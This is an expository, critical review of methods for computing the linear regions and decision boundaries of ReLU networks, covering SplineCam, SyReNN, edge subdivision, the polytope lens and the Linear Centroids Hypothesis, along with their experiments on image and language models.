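SplineCam computes the regions directly instead of sampling the slice, so it can't miss a thin region that falls between grid points. The corners it computes are accurate to within double-precision rounding error. The formulas for the pulled-back lines have simple proofs, but the supplement calls the search for faces "heuristic" and does not prove that the shortest way back always follows a single face.

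The method also requires piecewise affine layers. The abstract lists max-pooling among the supported operations and says the method avoids "architecture simplification". In the VGG experiments, however, Humayun and colleagues replaced the first max-pooling layer with average-pooling and the later ones with convolutions that skip positions. Both replacements are affine and add no boundaries, whereas max-pooling adds one wherever a different input becomes the largest. The VGG results are therefore exact for the modified networks, but a standard VGG16 would have additional boundaries.

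The areas also describe only the slice. The paper uses "volume" and "area" interchangeably, but a very large region can have a tiny area on the slice if the plane cuts only its corner.

SplineCam computes the decision boundary on a slice, so it can produce any number of inputs that lie on it. Each is a weighted blend of the three anchor images that define the plane. For a top and a pair of trousers, the boundary images combined features of both, which Humayun and colleagues took as evidence of a good decision function. But a blend of a top and trousers will usually look ambiguous, whatever the network has learned. Their other example is more informative. Some images on the boundary between the digits 2 and 3 looked plainly like a 3, which suggests the boundary was in the wrong place.

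### Is one orientation enough?

Humayun and colleagues argue in the supplement that a single slice may be representative even when the input has thousands of dimensions. For VGG11, they computed 20 randomly oriented slices around each of five TinyImageNet training images. For each image, the standard deviation of the average region area across the 20 slices was 13 to 30 times smaller than the standard deviation of individual region areas within a slice.

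This comparison is weak evidence, because averages vary less than the individual values behind them. An average over 400 independent regions would have a standard deviation 20 times smaller than that of single regions. It would be more useful to compare the standard deviation across orientations with the average area itself, which the supplement does not give. Each slice had an area of 0.005. If it contained 1,000 regions, the largest standard deviation across orientations would be about 3% of the average area, which would support the argument. With 10,000 regions, it would be about 27%.

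Even if the variation is small, it concerns only the average area around one image. The decision boundary could still differ between directions, as the cat classifier's boundary did between two slices. The test also used random orientations, so it did not examine slices through three images, whose orientation is set by the data.

### Earlier and later exact methods

The abstract's description of SplineCam as the "first provably exact method" for computing a network's geometry over a specified region is too broad. Four years earlier, in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) computed all the affine pieces of a network along a line, including for networks with convolutional and max-pooling layers. They applied the method to ACAS Xu, a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Along one line, they found a stretch where the advice changed from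 "weak left" to "strong left" and back, which sampling had missed.

*SyReNN* (2021) extended the method to two-dimensional slices and computed exact decision boundaries on them. The program stores each region as a list of corners and evaluates the next layer at those corners. If a unit has opposite signs at two of them, the program splits the region. On each of eight slices of the aircraft network, it found between 30,769 and 38,965 regions in 10 to 13 seconds, using 16 processor cores. It also supports max-pooling, and users who need more than machine precision can modify it to calculate with exact fractions.

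*SplineCam* does not cite either paper. Its main text makes the narrower claim that it is the first fast and scalable exact method for computing two-dimensional slices for many architectures. This is easier to defend, because Sotoudeh and Thakur published two-dimensional timings only for the aircraft network, while SplineCam also handled a modified VGG16. SplineCam's contribution is therefore mostly its scale and the measurements made with it. Maithra Raghu and colleagues had already described cutting up regions layer by layer in 2017, and Boris Hanin and David Rolnick had implemented it in 2019.

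In the same year as SplineCam, Berzins presented a faster method, edge subdivision, which tracks corners and edges instead of regions. In the worked network, the final unit is −1 at (2, 2) and +1 at (4, 2), so its boundary crosses the edge between them halfway, at (3, 2). Two cells share this edge, so a method that treats each cell separately computes the crossing twice. Berzins's method computes it once, and the saving grows with the number of dimensions. In two-dimensional tests, edge subdivision was on average 20 times faster than SplineCam, which Berzins attributes to SplineCam's graph operations on the CPU. Edge subdivision also works in more than two dimensions, but it becomes impractical above eight, even for small networks. Berzins's performance tests used four-layer networks with at most 40 units per layer, so they don't show how the method would perform on VGG16. *On the Geometry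 of Deep Learning* describes extending SplineCam to higher-dimensional slices as future work.

### The code and its recent uses

Humayun published the official code as *splinecam* (2023) and was still revising it in February 2024. Its documentation lists support for fully connected, convolutional, batch-normalization and average-pooling layers, with ReLU or leaky ReLU units. Max-pooling is missing, and skip connections are on the to-do list, although the paper says that the method can handle them. Users can fill some of these gaps by writing custom layers. According to the documentation, the code also requires a PyTorch version between 1.9 and 1.12, which is years out of date.

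Recent work has used SplineCam mainly to check or illustrate results on small problems. In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) used it on synthetic data to validate their method for finding points on a decision boundary. They note that SplineCam is limited to two dimensions and does not support max-pooling.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues used SplineCam to study activations far larger than the others in a network (*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, November 2026). They trained a fully connected network with skip connections on MNIST and drew the last layer's boundaries on a slice through three images. Setting the largest activation in that layer's input to zero raised the number of regions from 3,083 to 4,558, with more boundaries close to the images. For bigger models,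 including language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, they estimated the density of boundaries instead of computing the regions. They did this by counting the units that changed sign between test points around an input.

Researchers still often approximate the regions even where they could compute them exactly. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) maps the regions of a network with a two-dimensional input by testing a uniform grid of points. This is simple to program, but a grid can miss small regions, so the count is a lower bound.

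## Whether the geometry helps people interpret networks

The theorems and SplineCam can describe a piecewise affine network exactly, giving the affine map it applies to any input and the position of the nearby boundaries. This does not yet explain the network's answer. Someone who asks why a classifier labelled a photograph "cat" usually wants to know which recognizable properties, such as whiskers, the network detected and how they affected the answer. Interpretability researchers call these properties features.

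In the introduction to *SplineCam*, Humayun and colleagues explain why they study the geometry of a network's map from inputs to outputs rather than its weights or activations. Many settings of the weights produce exactly the same function. For example, the function stays the same if two units swap places along with their connections, or if a ReLU unit's incoming weights and offset are multiplied by five and its outgoing weights are divided by five. Activations, the outputs of the units, can also mislead, because an attacker can change an image's activations without pushing it across the decision boundary. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* likewise presents the regions as a way to see inside the "black box" while a network learns and predicts.

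This argument supports studying the regions and the Jacobian of the whole network, since neither rewriting changes them. It gives less support to studying centroids computed at a hidden layer, because the fivefold rescaling moves those centroids without changing the function, as in the first section's worked example.

### Region density and toxic text

Balestriero discussed two earlier applications in *Want to Understand Neural Networks?*, a February 2025 interview on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. One concerns grokking, in which a network starts to perform well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* reports a similar delay in robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. A four-layer network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits became more robust to them after about 10,000 training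 steps, well after its accuracy on ordinary test images had levelled off.

To follow the regions during training, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk typically chose 25 perpendicular directions around an image and took a small step both ways along each. They counted the units that were active at some of these 50 points and inactive at others. This count usually fell at first, rose until the network had fitted the training data, and then fell again as region boundaries moved towards the decision boundary. This second fall began before the delayed robustness appeared. They write that they do not fully understand why the region boundaries first gather around the data and later leave it.

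They also connect the regions to circuits, the groups of connected units that interpretability researchers try to identify. Since each region has its own set of active units, the density of regions measures how many different circuits operate near an input. But knowing which units are active is not enough to know what they compute together. Researchers can use the density to track how training is progressing, but they can learn very little from it about which features the network has learned.

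The second application is a detector for toxic text. Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, computed seven numbers for each text at each layer of a language model. Four summarize the share of active units across the text's tokens, and three summarize the tokens' distances from the nearest boundary. Llama2-7B has 32 layers, so each text yields 224 numbers. A linear classifier trained on them reached an AUC of 99.18%, compared with 82.08% for the best of six existing detectors. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one.

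This comparison is hard to interpret because many of the toxic examples in the test set are ordinary documents with a toxic sentence inserted at a random position. A classifier could succeed by detecting the abrupt change of subject. Inserting harmless sentences into other documents would control for this. The features also did well on Wikipedia comments, which had no inserted sentences, with an AUC of 99.88% against 98.85% for the best entry in a public competition, so they clearly carry information about toxicity. But a score built from 224 averages does not show which words mattered or how the model processed them, and Balestriero and colleagues consider the features best suited to coarse-grained tasks.

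### Directions or regions

Most work on features starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction in a layer's activation space. The farther the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Individual units often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret than some directions that combine many units.

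In September 2022, Black, Sharkey and colleagues at the company Conjecture proposed adding regions to this picture in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, which started from the 2018 spline papers. They pointed out that lengthening an activation vector can switch later units on or off, so the same direction may not have the same meaning at every length. They suggested treating a group of neighbouring regions, which usually have similar affine maps, as the basic unit of meaning.

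The experiments partly supported this idea. Clusters of activations in an image classifier and in GPT-2 mostly had a single recognizable meaning, such as one kind of animal or strings of DNA. Clusters based only on which units were active could also be meaningful. But directions found by a standard method for factoring data were largely consistent in meaning too, as the linear hypothesis predicts. Boundaries were only slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. When vectors were lengthened, many changed class far from the origin, where boundaries were sparse, contrary to the third prediction that they would change class where boundaries were dense.

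Commenters on the post raised two objections that also apply to later work. One noted that every ReLU network, even one with random weights, divides its space into polytopes, so the existence of these regions does not show that they are useful for interpretation. Another asked how regions would help someone extract what photographs of sunny days share and combine it with a photograph of a duck. With directions, one can do this by addition. Sharkey agreed that how to do it with regions was a major open question, because clustering groups similar inputs without separating the features that each group combines. Black and colleagues wrote that they were "not sure" whether the gains justified the extra complexity.

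### The Linear Centroids Hypothesis

In April 2026, Balestriero and three coauthors proposed in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun et al., 2026) that a network's features are directions among its centroids, not its activations. This keeps the idea that features are directions but ties them to the function the network computes. To find the centroid for an input, a researcher computes the row-sum of the Jacobian of some part of the network, such as a layer or block. Standard interpretability tools can then be applied to the centroids in place of activations.

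Their motivation is that activations can contain information that the network never uses, for instance because a later layer might multiply it by zero. They call a feature spurious if it is present in the activations but does not influence the output. They expect centroids to leave such features out because the Jacobian depends on what the chosen part of the network does with its input.

As an illustration, Walker and colleagues trained a small network to separate the inside of a star from the outside. During training, the centroids of points along the star's edges gradually came to lie along straight lines. In a power diagram, the boundary between two neighbouring cells is perpendicular to the line joining their centroids, so if the centroids of successive cells lie on one line, the boundaries between them are parallel. They describe such boundaries as a tightly packed band, but this does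 not follow, because the spacing also depends on the radii, which they acknowledge they did not study.

### Tests on image models

The most direct test of spurious features used Fashion-MNIST. Walker and colleagues coloured its pictures of clothing in ten colours and varied how closely colour matched the type of clothing. They trained five networks at each of six levels of correlation, then trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to identify the colour. Probes on the activations could identify it even when colour was irrelevant to the task, whereas probes on the centroids succeeded only to the extent that colour and clothing were correlated. The paper plots this result, like most of the others, without giving the accuracies in the text.

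The result has two other possible explanations. First, when colour is perfectly correlated with clothing type, a probe can identify a shirt's colour from its shape. Rising accuracy therefore does not show that the network uses colour, unless the probe's test images have random colours. Second, the two probes used different stages of the computation. The activations came from the input to the network's final two-layer classifier, whereas the centroids also depended on that classifier's hidden layer, which may already have discarded irrelevant colours. A probe on the hidden layer's activations would be a fairer comparison.

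A second set of tests used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and reconstruct each vector from only a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one recognizable feature. Walker and colleagues trained separate dictionaries on activations and on centroids from DINOv2, a vision transformer, using photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. A linear probe classified new images more accurately with the centroid dictionary than with the activation dictionary, and more of the centroid dictionary's entries were in use on those images. The centroid dictionary also gave higher accuracy when the classes were ten breeds of dog.

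Walker and colleagues also matched each DINOv2 entry with the most similar entry in a dictionary for DINOv3, its successor. The centroid entries had close matches, while many activation entries had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. They interpret the poor matches as a sign of spurious features. But separately trained models have no obvious reason to use the same coordinates, so the close matches, not the poor ones, need explaining. One possible cause is a component shared by all centroids. If the calculation includes a block's shortcut connection, the Jacobian contains an identity matrix, which adds the same vector of ones to every centroid in both models. Subtracting each model's average centroid first would remove that component.

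Centroids can also serve as saliency maps. Averaging the centroids of many slightly altered copies of a photograph produces a clearer picture than a single centroid, much as the older SmoothGrad method does with gradients. Julius Adebayo and colleagues had shown in 2018 that some saliency methods give nearly the same picture for trained and untrained networks, so those pictures could not show what a network had learned. Walker and colleagues repeated the check and found that averaged centroids from randomly initialized networks were uninformative. This rules out one serious failure, although they judged the pictures by eye. It does not show that the highlighted pixels caused a particular classification.

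### Tests on language models

For GPT2-Large, Walker and colleagues used a case with a known answer. Clement and Joseph had found in 2023, by intervening on each unit of a layer in turn, that one unit in layer 31 promotes the word "an". Walker and colleagues gave the model a prompt about climbing an apple tree and picking a fruit, and scored each unit in the layer by how much altering it changed the centroid:

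score of unit i = average of ‖μ_x − μ_x⁽ⁱ⁾‖ / ‖μ_x‖

Here μ_x is the centroid at x, μ_x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the centroid after the change to unit i, and the average covers 256 points near the model's internal representation of the last token. The "an" unit scored above the 99.8th percentile. The layer has 5,120 hidden units, so about ten of them score that high.

The method therefore shortened the list of candidates considerably. It still involves evaluating a change to every unit, but only one block of the model has to be recomputed instead of the final prediction. The score doesn't connect a unit to the word "an". Clement and Joseph had made that connection by looking at the model's output, and anyone applying the score to an unfamiliar unit would have to do the same.

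In their last test, Walker and colleagues applied a probe to datasets of true and false statements. The probe was the difference between the average vector for likely text and the average vector for unlikely text in layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. It worked better with centroids than with activations, and they conclude that centroids capture the action of outputting a truthful statement. A simpler explanation is that the centroid probe detects plausibility, since true statements are often more probable than false ones. Testing it on false statements to which the model assigns high probability would help distinguish the two explanations.

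According to the main text, extracting centroids takes about 10–15% longer than extracting activations. That matches the DINO experiment, where centroids took 8.7 seconds and activations took 7.8. In the appendix's timings for Llama, however, centroids took 2,329 seconds, about five times as long as the 470 seconds for activations.

### What the row-sum leaves out

Opposite gradients can cancel and leave the centroid at zero. Suppose a two-class network outputs the scores x1 and −x1, so that it classifies inputs by the sign of x1. Its Jacobian has the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so its centroid is (0, 0) everywhere, the same as for a network that ignores its input.

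The problem extends to ordinary classifiers, which convert their scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, while the centroid of the whole network is the gradient of the sum of the scores. So adding the same function of the input to every score can change all the centroids without changing any predictions.

Something similar happens in GPT-2. Later layers receive a block's output through layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates and so removes anything the block adds equally to all of them. One can therefore subtract the mean from each hidden unit's outgoing weights without changing the model's predictions. Each unit's outgoing weights then add up to zero, and the rows of the block's Jacobian add up to the zero vector. As a result, the centroid of the block without its shortcut connection is zero for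 every input, and the score that picked out the "an" unit is undefined. This particular change does not work in Llama, because its normalization does not subtract the mean.

The original argument for studying geometry instead of weights was that different weights can give the same function. But networks that compute the same function can also have different centroids for their internal blocks, so these centroids are less firmly grounded in the input-output map than Walker and colleagues suggest.

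Centroids may still be useful in practice. In a block with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the centroid is a sum of the active units' incoming weight vectors, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient. It therefore summarizes which units are active, which is often informative about the input. Repeating the experiments with random numbers in place of the vector of ones would show whether the row-sum has any special value. If random combinations worked equally well, the benefit would come from the activation pattern and not from the centroid's role in a power diagram.

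GPT-2, Llama and DINO use smooth nonlinearities, so the Jacobian that Walker and colleagues compute at each input only approximates the network near that input, and its row-sum is no longer the centroid of an actual cell.

### Features inside a single region

All inputs in a region have the same centroid, even if their outputs differ. For example, the inputs −1 and 1 lie in the same region of the unit ReLU(x + 10), but they produce 9 and 11, which a later threshold at 10 can separate.

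This example exposes a gap in the theoretical argument for the hypothesis. Lemma 3.1 of the paper states that if a ReLU network represents two sets of inputs as distinct features, their activations must form linear directions at some layer. It adds, correctly, that the network need not use these directions, since later layers can erase a distinction. But the proof that the directions must exist assumes that distinct features require different patterns of active units, which is false for the inputs −1 and 1.

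If a final linear threshold separates the two sets, a hyperplane must separate their activations in the last hidden layer, so a version of the conclusion still holds for activations. But the centroid hypothesis needs the assumption that failed, because two inputs can have different centroids only if the Jacobian differs between them.

In the 2019 experiments, full-sized networks almost never placed two images in the same region, so exact ties are rare. But two images in neighbouring regions can have nearly identical centroids and substantially different outputs. One could test how much this matters by measuring how much of the difference in outputs comes from the change in the affine map and how much from applying similar maps to different inputs.

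### A vocabulary shared between regions

Some work on sparse autoencoders helps explain why a list of regions is hard to interpret. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025), which Balestriero coauthored, studies autoencoders that keep only the K largest coefficients. It proves that their regions form a power diagram, with one potential cell for each choice of K dictionary entries. The centroid of a cell can be the average of the K corresponding encoder vectors.

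They then find that the piecewise affine autoencoder that reconstructs the data most accurately fits a separate set of directions to the data in each region. In a test with 100 points in three clusters, an autoencoder of this kind had a smaller error than the sparse one. But its coefficients have no common meaning, because the first coefficient in one region is unrelated to the first in the next. The partition alone does not provide a dictionary that all regions share. A sparse autoencoder is somewhat less accurate, but it uses the same dictionary everywhere, so a person who has learned what an entry means can recognize it in many regions.

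A shared dictionary is not sufficient either. Budd and colleagues point to a 2025 experiment in which Thomas Heap and coauthors trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. An automated test rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers, so features can look meaningful without reflecting anything the model has learned. The same control would help test the Linear Centroids Hypothesis. Researchers could train one dictionary on the centroids of DINOv2 and another on the centroids of a randomly initialized copy, then compare how well each dictionary classifies new images.
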